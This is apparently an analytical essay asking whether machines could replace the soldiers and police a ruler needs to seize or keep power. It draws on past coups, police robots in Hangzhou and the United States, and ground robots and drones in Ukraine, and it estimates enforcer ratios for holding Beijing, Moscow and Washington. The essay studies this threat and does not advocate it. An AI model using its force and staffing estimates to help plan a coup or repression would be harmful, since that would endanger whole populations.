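A handful of machines might be enough to seize power, judging by past coups, though force ratios suggest that a ruler would need an enormous number. Forethought, drawing on Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reports that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 150 overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon. If similar numbers of robots were enough, factory output would hardly limit a robot coup.

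They were enough because everyone else did not resist. The expectation that the plotters will win is central to Singh's account of why, and Forethought also includes fear of bloodshed, popular support for the plotters and inertia among the reasons. A successful plotter therefore takes over an intact army that can enforce his orders from the next day.

Ghana shows how much depends on this inheritance. Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup, stayed in office until 2001, and he obviously did not control the country with ten soldiers for two decades. He governed with Ghana's existing army, police and civil service. Gabon shows what happens without such an inheritance. French troops restored M'Ba within days, so the coup is a poor example of success. (Forethought dates it to 1963, but it took place in February 1964.)

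The small numbers also come only from successful coups. Forethought counts more than 200 of these between 1950 and 2010, but the dataset behind that count, compiled by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, contains about as many failures. About 8,600 soldiers took part in Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, according to the country's general staff. They were only about 1.5% of the armed forces, but more than a hundred times the number who had succeeded in Dahomey. The Turkish coup failed because loyal units, police and crowds opposed it.

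These cases also don't closely resemble the United States, China or Russia. Coups have been rare in mature democracies such as the United States, where, as Forethought notes, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. China and Russia are not democracies, but their security forces are far larger than Dahomey's and divided among more organisations, so a plotter would have many more commanders to win over or neutralise.

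### When the rest of the security forces refuse

Core replacement is meant for a situation in which human personnel stop obeying the ruler, which successful coup plotters have mostly avoided. If the personnel stay at home, the machines have to police the population alone. If they take up arms, the machines also have to defeat an army, and the ruler needs to replace nearly all of the armed forces, at least in the capital.

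Something close to this happened in Moscow in August 1991. The coup's leaders included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, and they sent thousands of troops into the city. Soldiers never stormed the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered. Some units changed sides, and the attempt collapsed within three days. It failed because the plotters could not rely on their troops, although they had far more than were used in the coups in Ghana, Dahomey and Gabon combined.

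Obedient machines might have changed the result. They could have carried out the orders that soldiers refused, and a quick victory might have persuaded wavering officers that the plotters would win. This is the best argument for core replacement. A machine force smaller than the human forces can be enough if its obedience convinces enough people that resistance is hopeless. Officers who expect to be alone in refusing will then go back to work, and the ruler will need far fewer machines than the force ratios imply.

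But expectations can shift against the ruler just as quickly. When refusal is open, each officer can see that others are refusing too, and more officers learn of it the longer it lasts. Davidson's tenth of the armed forces might be plenty on the first day, when everyone is confused, but far too few a month later. A ruler whose personnel have already refused can't count on their hesitation even on the first day.

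Holding only the capital would take more than a few battalions but far fewer people than holding the whole country. Quinlivan argues that an intervening power must bring the capital under visible order quickly or lose its credibility, and the same is probably true of a ruler whose police have walked out. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents, holding the capital would take about 440,000 people in Beijing, 260,000 in Moscow and 120,000 in the Washington area, assuming populations of 22, 13 and 6 million. These forces would be enough only while other cities stayed quiet, and sending any unit to help elsewhere would weaken the hold on the capital.

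Over longer periods, whether core replacement takes fewer enforcers than full replacement depends on how the public behaves. If people mostly obey, the ratio from occupied Germany gives about 320,000 enforcers in Russia and 750,000 in the United States, well below present forces. In China it gives 3.1 million, more than the regular police and the People's Armed Police combined. If armed revolt spreads across the country, a ratio of 20 enforcers per 1,000 people would exceed the entire present security forces in each of the three countries, and core replacement would take more enforcers than full replacement.

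That last case may be unlikely, since few rulers would keep their economy or their allies through it. The case where people mostly obey seems a better starting point for a lower estimate of core replacement, and Punjab's 5.7 per 1,000 is a reasonable allowance for serious unrest in parts of the country. These figures are all for people, and the number of machines needed depends on how much of an officer's work a machine can do.

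## What police robots in use have replaced so far

The best evidence on how much of an officer's work a robot can do comes from Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 robots have worked at road junctions since 1 May 2026. The city's police say the robots reduce the pressure on officers by 30–50% at busy times. Each robot probably saves about a third of a full-time officer's working hours, but only by watching, warning and directing traffic. Police elsewhere in China and in the United States have published less evidence, and most of their robots work alongside officers.

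### What the Hangzhou robots do

AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a wheeled robot 1.88 metres tall, made by the local company SUPCON Information. It has no gun and no power to arrest anyone. Its cameras and radar detect e-bike riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and the robot politely asks them to correct themselves.

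If someone ignores three reminders, the robot records the offence and sends it to a police early-warning centre, according to Global Times' *China’s first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026). The Thai news site MGR Online, reporting on the squad's launch, quotes an officer who says further measures then follow where appropriate. The robots may therefore create some work for officers as well as saving it, much as cameras did in Xinjiang.

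Around West Lake, the main tourist area, Hangzhou's traffic robots mostly guide pedestrians and give directions, while at large junctions they concentrate on offences such as illegal parking and overloaded e-bikes (*Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026)). They also perform eight standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights, but the lights already direct the traffic, so the gestures replace very little work. Traffic officers are most useful when the lights fail or a crash blocks the road, and Hangzhou still leaves accidents and emergencies to people.

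### How long the robots work

When Hangzhou's robot squad started, an officer said each robot could work 8 to 9 hours a day, according to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026). By September, the robots worked from 7:30 to 18:30, with a midday break to charge, and averaged more than nine hours on duty a day (骆 and 李, 2026, *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了*).

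The only precise count of hours is hard to interpret because the period it covers is unclear. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, June 2026) reports that the whole squad worked 647.7 hours and issued more than 25,000 warnings. If the total covers only the five-day May holiday, each robot averaged 8.6 hours a day, which fits what the police say. If it runs to late June, each averaged less than an hour a day.

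The number of warnings also casts doubt on the nine-hour figure. By mid-September the robots had issued more than 230,000. At the earlier rate of about 39 an hour per robot, that would have taken each robot only about three hours a day. If the robots really worked nine hours, the rate must have fallen to about 12 an hour. Smaller crowds after the holiday could explain part of the fall. Better behaviour could explain some more, since SUPCON says that monthly cases of helmetless riding and crossing stop lines fell by more than 40%, but that alone would only bring the rate down to about 23. It seems safest to assume a range of about three to nine hours a day.

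Robots elsewhere have similar limits. Patrol robots in Yunnan, in the south-west, work for 6 to 8 hours on one charge, according to *AI traffic robot 'Hangxing-1' debuts on streets of Hangzhou, China* (2025). The shift pattern on Chengdu's main square implies that each robot there works at most 9.6 hours a day. A traffic officer in the eastern city of Wuhu says that his robot can work around the clock (Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026)), but he was describing what it can do rather than the hours it is scheduled to work.

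Better charging may raise these figures. On 1 October Hangzhou opened a roadside booth where a robot can drive in and recharge itself. One officer told 中国新闻网, in *全国首个人机协同智慧岗亭亮相杭州街头* (2026), that officers previously had to find power for it. But Cao Hui, SUPCON's head of unmanned systems, told Reuters that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the cameras and radar.

### What "pressure" measures

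The police have published three results for the period to mid-September: more than 11,000 services to the public, more than 230,000 offences discouraged, and a 30–50% reduction in pressure on officers at main junctions in peak hours. *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次* (盛 and 李, 2026) attributes the first two to the city's traffic police, and LaPresse (2026) reports all three alongside the force's data. The police therefore appear to have measured their own project's effect, and the reports don't explain how. Reuters asked the police in August about similar figures from SUPCON and received no reply.

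A robot can reduce the pressure on officers without reducing the number of officers needed. 骆 and 李 use the word 负荷, which means load. An officer's load falls if a robot does the shouting, even if the officer stays at the junction for the whole shift. Wang Yinghui, the deputy head of a traffic squadron, said that the time saved lets officers drink some water, recover a little and pay more attention to emergencies and the public. Hangzhou's new booth has a place for officers to wash, eat and dry their raincoats, which suggests that the city expects them to keep working at the junction.

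Officials told Global Times that the squad's main purpose was to free officers to handle accidents, serious offences and safety inspections. This helps a busy police force, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a ruler depends on.

The 15 robots gave 230,000 warnings and provided 11,000 services over 137 days, or about 112 warnings and five services per robot per day. If a warning takes an officer ten seconds and a request for directions two minutes, each robot did about half an hour of active work a day. That understates what it replaced, because an officer at a junction also spends time watching, and riders may behave better when they see a uniform. But some of the warnings may be work that no officer would have done, since a busy officer would probably let many minor offences pass.

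### A substitution ratio for Hangzhou

The simplest calculation is to count an hour of a robot's time as equal to an hour of an officer's. A robot that works nine hours every day provides 3,285 hours a year, and an officer works 1,760, so one robot would replace at most 1.9 officers, and the 15 robots would replace at most 28.

A more realistic estimate can use the reported reduction in pressure as a proxy for the share of an officer's work that the robot takes over. The reduction applies only in peak hours, assumed in the table to be two two-hour periods every day of the year. The estimate also depends on how many officers would otherwise be at the junction. The police haven't published that number, but one or two seems likely.

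Support work has to be subtracted from the saving. SUPCON's robots move between set positions without remote control, but police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. If one person watches all 15 robots for nine hours a day, that takes about 220 hours a year for each robot. Half an hour a day of cleaning, moving and small repairs adds 180 hours, for a total of about 400.

| Assumption | Officer hours saved per robot per year | Substitution ratio |
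|---|---|---|
| A robot hour equals an officer hour, nine hours a day | 3,285 | 1.9 |
| 30–50% of two officers' work in peak hours | 876–1,460 | 0.5–0.8 |
| The same, less support work | 476–1,060 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 30–50% of one officer's work in peak hours | 438–730 | 0.2–0.4 |
| The same, less support work | 38–330 | 0.0–0.2 |

A realistic ratio is therefore between zero and 0.6, with 0.3 as a middle value. At 0.3, Hangzhou's 15 robots save the hours of four or five full-time officers. The assumption about peak hours matters most. If officers would otherwise have stood at the junction all day and the robot relieved them equally throughout, the ratio for two officers would rise to between 0.9 and 1.6 after subtracting support work. But if a city posts officers mainly for rush hour, running a robot at other times saves no officer hours.

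The ratio could improve without any great advance in robotics. In September an upgrade let the robots turn to face any side of the junction; before, they could watch only one direction. *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (王 and 李, 2026) reports that the robots can now also plan their own routes between positions and adjust how long they stay at each. A robot that can cover an area instead of a single spot may replace more of an officer's time, though it still has to leave one position to watch another.

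These machines are also few. SUPCON told Reuters that nearly 50 were at work in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. At a ratio of 0.3 officers per robot, 200 robots would save the hours of 60 of the country's 1.8 million officers. Even at the upper bound, they would save the hours of fewer than 400.

### Patrols and police stations in other Chinese cities

The strongest claim that a robot has taken over a whole post comes from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot directs traffic at a busy junction with no traffic officers on site. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026), apparently about the same machine, says it has managed the morning rush hour since 6 March. If the rush lasts two hours and the robot works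 250 days a year, it would fill the whole post but replace only 500 hours of work a year, or 0.3 of an officer, before subtracting any time people spend supporting it.

The neighbourhood of Bantian, in the same district, also has what the police call a robot police station. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) lists humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol cars there. The machines patrol, look for unusual behaviour and help to find missing people. Human commanders watch the machines' video and give the orders, while officers on the ground work alongside the machines. The police have not said how many machines or staff the station has, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of machines to staff. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the authorities intend the robots to assist officers rather than replace them.

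NDTV Profit also describes humanoids on foot patrol in Bantian, but this may be a mix-up. The height and weight it gives match those of the PM01, a robot that accompanied an officer in another part of Shenzhen in February 2025, according to EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025). Viral videos often carry the wrong caption, which can make a few robots seem like many.

Four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots have patrolled Chengdu alongside human officers since June 2025. As long as an officer walks with the robot, the patrol needs as many people as before, so the substitution ratio is close to zero, though the robot may help the patrol notice more. Beijing's technology district of Yizhuang claims larger gains in *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025), but its patrol system still includes 15 cars with people in them, along with 18 driverless vehicles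 and two robot dogs.

### From marathons to riots

The closest police robots have come to crowd control is at sporting events. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that humanoid robots joined a patrol team at four points around a stadium during the race on 1 November 2026. They warned pedestrians and watched places that fixed cameras did not cover. A representative of the manufacturer, DEEP Robotics, called marathons a good place to start because the crowds are dense and the tasks repetitive. Marathon crowds are also friendly, and a robot that asks spectators to step back depends on their willingness to do it.

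China's People's Armed Police has sketched an all-machine riot squad. Its drones could find a protest's organisers and its armoured vehicles could block streets, but to detain people it would have to catch and restrain them without killing them, which no police robot now in use does. Even if the squad worked, somebody would still have to transport, guard and question the prisoners.

| Machines | Status | Officers involved |
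|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, 15 traffic robots | In daily use since May 2026 | At the same junctions |
| Longgang, traffic robot | In use since March 2026, mornings | None on site, by one account |
| Bantian, robot police station | In use since July 2026 | Commanders and street patrols |
| Chengdu, mixed patrol | In use since June 2025 | Walk with the robots |
| Hangzhou Marathon, humanoids | Event duty, November 2026 | Work with the robots |
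| People's Armed Police riot squad | Proposed | None in the squad |

### Security robots and drones in the United States

American police have tried robots on patrol and in some cases given them up. In 2023 New York rented a K5, a wheeled security robot from the company Knightscope, to patrol the Times Square subway station at night. It couldn't climb stairs, and police officers accompanied it, so its substitution ratio was zero at best, and below zero if the work of charging and repairing it is counted. The police withdrew it after a few months. The city had also returned a leased robot dog in 2021 after public criticism, but it brought the model back two years later. Hangzhou's robots may face less public criticism, either because residents object less or because they have fewer ways to object.

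Drones have a better record. In 2018 Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls ahead of its officers. The drone usually arrives first, and if the pilot sees that nothing is wrong, the police don't need to send a car. The department has reported that, on calls where it sends a drone, it avoids roughly a fifth to a quarter of the dispatches officers would otherwise have made. This is the nearest thing to a measured saving from robots in American policing.

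A quarter fewer dispatches can still require more staff, because each drone flight takes a pilot's time. Suppose a drone flies to 100 calls and makes a car unnecessary at 25 of them. If each visit would have taken one officer half an hour, the drone saves 12.5 hours. If each flight needs 15 minutes of a pilot's time, 100 flights take 25 hours, and the police need more staff than before. With two officers per car, they break even. The calls that a drone can settle from the air are also likely to be the shortest and simplest, so the time saved may be less. Drones that fly themselves would need less staff time, because one person could supervise several at once.

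Few people in American policing expect robots to replace officers soon. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, a police lieutenant in California, suggests that humanoids could take minor reports, translate at public counters and direct traffic after collisions, but he would leave high-priority incidents to people. He notes that courts have yet to decide whether a humanoid can lawfully take part in enforcement and who is responsible if it injures somebody. A ruler who already ignored the law would not have to wait for the courts, but would still need robots that could do the work.

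### How much police work machines can do now

The police robots now in use watch, warn and direct people, but they don't arrest, search or decide what to do when two people give different accounts of a fight. Remote-controlled robots are a partial exception. American police send them into buildings where suspects have barricaded themselves, and in 2016 police in Dallas used one to kill a gunman with explosives. But people controlled those robots and made the decisions, and the robots made the work less dangerous for officers without reducing their hours.

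Headcounts don't divide officers' time between these tasks. The shares below are rough guesses, and they cover sworn officers only.

| Task | What machines do now | Guess at share of officers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Watching: patrols, guard posts | Much of it, on familiar routes | 15–25% |
| Warning and directing: traffic, crowds, directions | Much of it, in routine conditions | 5–10% |
| Calls: disputes, accidents, people in distress | Little beyond a first look by drone | 20–30% |
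| Investigation and court | Software helps; robots do almost nothing | 15–20% |
| Arrest, search, entry and custody | Remote-controlled entry in rare cases | 10–15% |
| Reports, briefings and training | Software helps with reports | 15–20% |

By these guesses, officers spend 20–35% of their hours watching, warning and directing. If robots relieved them of 30–50% of that work, as the police claim for peak hours in Hangzhou, that would save 6–18% of all officers' hours, before counting support work. Full replacement of the police is a long way off, and building more of today's robots would not bring it much closer, because officers would still have to do the other tasks.

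Accuracy is one reason why police robots give warnings but don't make arrests. SUPCON claims that its robots recognise offences with more than 95% accuracy. If one warning in 20 were wrong, the robots would have wrongly warned about 11,500 people by September. That probably did most of them little harm, but wrongful arrests at the same rate would be disastrous.

For core replacement, the tasks that robots have not taken over matter more than their share of hours suggests. A ruler whose police have refused orders can manage without traffic wardens for a month, but he still needs people or machines to clear a square, search a building and hold prisoners. Today's police robots still have a substitution ratio of zero for that work.

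## What drones and ground robots have replaced in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested machines on a far larger scale than any police force has. Ukraine's ground robots are uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks that an operator usually steers from a distance. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. The robots have taken over some of the most dangerous work at the front, but the enemy destroys them quickly and they need many people to support them. Neither Ukraine's army nor Russia's appears to have shrunk as a result.

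### How many robots Ukraine has ordered and uses

In April 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukraine would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than double the 2025 total (Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026)). The ministry seems to have missed that deadline, since its total in late August was still just over 22,000 (*Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026)). President Volodymyr Zelensky has set a higher target of 50,000 robots supplied during 2026, which an official at the procurement organisation Brave1 says Ukraine should easily meet (Open Forum's *Metal goes first*).

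Many of the contracted robots have not yet reached the front. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says only that units have received "thousands", including 2,069 through an online marketplace where they choose their own equipment (*Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026*, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported earlier that about a third of the 3,062 robots ordered through that marketplace had arrived.

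The ministry doesn't publish how many robots are in service, but the number of missions gives a rough estimate. Robots made about 1,000 a day in October. Crews generally recharge a robot overnight, according to Korshak in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, so few robots can make more than one long run a day. If each robot went out every other day, about 2,000 did all the recorded work.

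The mission count covers only successful missions, and it may leave out combat, since the ministry describes the missions as supply and evacuation. Units earn points for each mission that they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to report every run. Some of the fourfold rise since January may therefore come from more complete reporting.

Much of the early growth in missions came from more units adopting robots. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that missions rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, while the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230. Units averaged slightly more than 60 missions each in both months.

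### Supply, evacuation and mines

Aerial drones created most of the work that ground robots now do. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front, so lorries have to stop well short of it. Soldiers then took ammunition, food and water forward in pickups, on motorcycles and finally on their backs. Robots now do much of that carrying.

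Estimates of how ground robots are used differ widely. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. In The Insider's *Robots in arms*, an officer in the army's ground systems section puts supply and evacuation at 47% and engineering, which includes laying and clearing mines, at about 25%, with combat and special tasks making up the rest. The brigade may not be typical, but its figures fit better with the ministry's statement that the overwhelming majority of the robots it has ordered are for supply.

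In some units, robots have taken over nearly all of this work. They carry out up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and the 3rd Assault Brigade says they do all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. The manufacturer of the Termit, a tracked robot that carries about 200 kg, says one of them laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian drones destroyed it. Fedorov wants robots to do all frontline supply. Around the end of 2025, Korshak guessed that less than a tenth of Ukraine's forces had seriously shifted from ordinary vehicles to ground robots. If that guess was right, Fedorov's goal is a long way off.

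Whether the robots save labour depends on what they replace. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tonnes in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. The table compares three ways of moving that load. It assumes that a soldier carries 25 kg on a six-hour round trip, that two people in a pickup carry a tonne in two hours, and that everyone works 1,760 hours a year. The figure for the robot battalion's size comes from another brigade, which Korshak visited.

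| Method | Load per trip | Trips a month | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 25 kg | 12,000 | about 490 |
| Pickup | 1,000 kg | 300 | about 8 |
| Ground robot | 200 kg | 1,500 | 200–250 |

Moving the load by robot takes about half as many people as carrying it on foot, but at least 25 times as many as using pickups. The comparison somewhat overstates the robots' relative staffing needs, because their battalion also does other work and the other two rows leave out mechanics and cooks. Even so, an army would probably go back to pickups if it could drive them safely.

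Aerial drones have taken over more of the fighting. They destroyed 80% of the people, equipment and vehicles that Ukraine targeted in 2025, and struck more than 800,000 targets, according to Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. Artillery, aircraft and missiles destroyed the rest. This mostly shows one weapon replacing another, since people still fly the drones.

### Positions taken and held without infantry

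Ground robots have sometimes fought without infantry. Near Kupiansk in February 2026, armed robots, robots packed with explosives and aerial drones cleared a Russian strongpoint without any Ukrainian soldiers entering the battlefield, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*. In April Zelensky reported that machines had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry. A specialist company in the 3rd Assault Brigade then claimed more than 100 robot attacks (South China Morning Post's *Ukraine unit says it has launched over 100 robot attacks*).

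Most of these accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has good reason to publicise successes. One apparent failure is known only from Russian sources, which say that Ukraine sent 28 robots with grenade launchers or explosives against positions near Lyman in October 2026, and that Russian drones repelled the attack. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) notes that Ukraine has confirmed neither the number nor the result.

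Soldiers usually have to move in even after a successful robot attack. In one attack in the Kharkiv region in 2025, a robot blew up the entrance to a Russian shelter and a second approached. The Russians surrendered, and drones escorted two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position, where soldiers took them prisoner. Infantry who had waited about 5 km away then occupied the shelter without firing a shot.

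The best example of a robot holding ground is a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, which guarded a crossroads for about six weeks in 2025. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a 45-day mission with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, and quotes an officer who says the robot was alone at the position. The Insider reports instead that operators sent it out every morning and brought it back every evening. If so, it replaced a daytime guard, which takes about half as many people as a round-the-clock post.

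Drones supported the robot by watching the area continuously and passing targets to its operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The robot took over the most dangerous position at the post, while people further back did the rest of the work. Kirichenko writes that soldiers still have to clear and hold built-up areas when small Russian groups slip in.

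### How long ground robots last

Reports differ on how often ground robots are lost. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived two sorties on average, according to The Insider. A commander in the Khartiia corps says robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). A manufacturer said one brigade lost two to five robots a day in late 2025. But Korshak reports that losing even one is "a big deal that doesn't happen every week", and that crews choose their routes carefully.

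The shortest lifespans can't be typical of the whole front. At October's rate, Ukraine's robots complete about 377,000 missions a year. If each robot lasted four missions, Ukraine would lose 94,000 a year, almost four times the 25,000 it planned to order. That order would be enough for a year if the average robot lasted 15 missions. Donors paid for about half of the robots in the brigade Korshak visited. If they paid for half of all Ukraine's robots, the supply would be 50,000 a year and the average could be as low as seven or eight missions. The true average may be higher than 15 if many of the ordered robots haven't arrived or the fleet is growing.

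Figures for Russian losses are less reliable. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Some robots may have survived a hit, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Researchers who count only losses visible in photographs and videos had found 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots lost by 1 April 2026. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again, so attrition can return people to jobs that robots had taken over.

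### How many FPV drones reach a target

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers through its camera, usually straight into the target, so even a successful attack usually destroys the drone. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian drone team for six months, recorded that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming (Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*). Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties.

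Another soldier told 112.ua that 30–35% was normal and that his own unit achieved almost 50%. The two accounts roughly agree. A drone specialist interviewed for the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* objects that observers like Jajcay worked in improvised groups outside the army's normal system for directing fire. This is a reason to doubt Jajcay's view that most armies shouldn't buy FPV drones, but it doesn't refute his count. The count may be out of date because more drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but can snag or break.

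Jajcay also found that a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them from taking off. If none could be repaired, factories would have to build about three drones for each hit at his 43% hit rate, and more than four at a 30% rate.

### What attrition does to yearly production

If machines last three months on average, a fleet of 100,000 would need 400,000 new machines a year to stay the same size. The table shows the same calculation for different lifespans, assuming one mission every two days.

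| How long each machine lasts | Average life | Replacements a year for a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 missions | 8 days | about 4.6 million |
| 15 missions | 1 month | about 1.2 million |
| 45 missions | 3 months | about 400,000 |
| Peacetime, 5% lost a year | 5 years | 25,000 |

By the same calculation, 25,000 new robots a year are enough to keep only about 2,000 working in Ukraine. Repairs help, and one Ukrainian brigade uses robots to tow damaged ones back from the front. But the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of more than 180, and no plausible repair rate would close that gap. A country could build a large fleet slowly in peacetime and still lose most of it in the first weeks of a war.

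### The people behind each machine

Korshak guessed that the battalion he visited had 200 to 250 people present. It ran dozens of robots. If it had 50, that would be four to five people per robot. The work behind each launch includes driving the robot, gathering intelligence, maintaining the machine, hauling it forward on a trailer and protecting it on the way, while commanders coordinate it with the rest of the battle. The battalion's commander had more robots than people to operate them, so he could use most of them in a surge but couldn't keep them all running.

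A pilot flies an FPV drone, usually with a navigator who follows the video and gives directions. Technicians prepare the drones and adjust their radios to avoid jamming. The Australian Army Research Centre says that training in Ukraine takes three months on average and that each type of drone requires its own skills. Armies therefore have to train people as well as buy machines. Some brigades can't spare soldiers for months of robot training, according to Open Forum.

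Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones and ground robots, have about 20,000 people, or 2.2% of the armed forces, and plan to grow to about 45,000. These figures exclude the drone units in ordinary brigades and battalions. Russia founded a similar branch in November 2025. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that the Russian branch already had about 80,000 people and would roughly double that year, but this is one side's estimate of its enemy. Both branches are growing because the armies have more machines.

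Large drones have also long needed many people to run them. Around 2011 the US Air Force needed roughly 170 to 180 people to keep one patrol of Predator or Reaper drones going day and night. A patrol typically had four aircraft so that one could always be overhead, or about 45 people per aircraft. Only a few were pilots, and many others repaired the aircraft or studied the video.

### How far autonomy has reduced the crews

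Software had barely changed these ratios by 2026. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. He cites a robotics executive's estimate that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most "autonomous" robots follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions. Korshak's contacts told him that their ground robots always need a human operator.

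Craters, mud and ruins make driving on the ground harder to automate than flying. Ground robots also lose their control links. On one evacuation near Pokrovsk, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way, survived a drone strike and briefly lost contact with its operator. Software that could finish such a journey alone would demand much less of an operator's attention. Developers are working on automatic switching between radio channels and navigation without GPS.

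Even good driving software would save only a small share of the labour that the robots need. If each mission takes four hours, October's missions took about 126,000 hours of driving, or the work of some 860 full-time operators. At 4.5 people per robot, the 2,000 robots in use need about 9,000 people. If one operator could supervise four robots, the saving would be about 650 people, or 7%. This estimate is crude because operators also plan and wait, but the people who repair, move and protect the robots would still have most of their work to do.

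In a much-quoted 2018 forecast of far larger gains, the Australian general Mick Ryan suggested that a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers might shrink by 2030 to 250 or 300 people with several thousand robots (Layton, in *Our New Model Robot Armies*). If "several thousand" means 3,000, that is about 11 robots per person. The Ukrainian battalion has roughly one robot for every 4.5 people, about one-fiftieth of that ratio. Ryan's count may include small sensors and aerial drones. Layton also warned that such an army would need many skilled technicians.

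### Why the armies have not shrunk

Ukraine's armed forces still have about 900,000 people, an estimate based on the share who serve in the drone branch. Russia has repeatedly raised its authorised number of troops, though casualties may be reducing its actual strength. There is no sign that having more drones has allowed either government to dismiss soldiers.

One reason is that the two sides' machines cancel out some of each other's advantages. Russian drones make roads impassable, so Ukraine needs robots to carry supplies and more people to operate them. An army with robots might save many more soldiers if its enemy had no drones. Infantry also remain necessary because, as the Australian Army Research Centre argues, drones can't hold ground or exercise authority. Its analysts even say that drones have increased the demand for human labour.

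The machines may still have replaced some soldiers, even though the headcount stayed steady. Ukraine adopted robots partly because it was short of soldiers, and without the robots it might have needed a larger army or lost more territory. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, believes that robots could cut the need for frontline infantry by as much as 30% in 2026. The armed forces have a similar goal for the hardest sectors. Both figures are hopes, and they cover only part of the army. According to a 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model, systematic use of robots might also reduce casualties in the units they support by up to 30%.

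The main benefit of using robots is that they save lives, because the operator survives when an enemy drone destroys the robot. Ukraine lost six robots trying to rescue one wounded soldier before a seventh brought him out after 33 days. The state pays 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000, when a soldier dies, which The Insider calculates would buy and deploy around 35 robots. Russian commanders seem to risk soldiers instead of robots more often. A Russian drone developer complains that they fear losing expensive robots and find it easier to risk a soldier.

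### What carries over to internal security

Robots in a peaceful city would also need support staff, but probably far fewer, because they wouldn't need an armed escort or a trailer to the front. At 4.5 people per machine, the 1,320 machines that would guard 1,000 posts in the first section's example would need about 5,900 people, more than the 5,000 guards they replaced. The estimate for Hangzhou was only about 400 hours of support a year per robot, or about 300 people for the same fleet. Unrest would raise that number because robots would need more repairs and protection, and the ruler would be least able to rely on the support staff during that time.

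Attrition should be much lower at home than in Ukraine as long as opponents are unarmed. A crowd can tip over a robot or cover its cameras, but it can't hunt robots with explosive drones day and night. Armed rebels might, because FPV drones are cheap and can be built from commercial parts, so a ruler planning for civil war should assume robot lifespans closer to Ukraine's than to Hangzhou's. Control links would be easier to protect at home because the state can use its own telephone network, and it can place chargers where it likes. But it would have to keep that network running during protests, when governments often want to shut it down.

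What machines have done in battle is less useful for police work. Soldiers sometimes surrender to an armed robot because it will otherwise kill them, but nothing in Ukraine shows that a robot can subdue a person without killing them. The robots' success in delivering supplies also matters less for police, who can use vans where roads are open.

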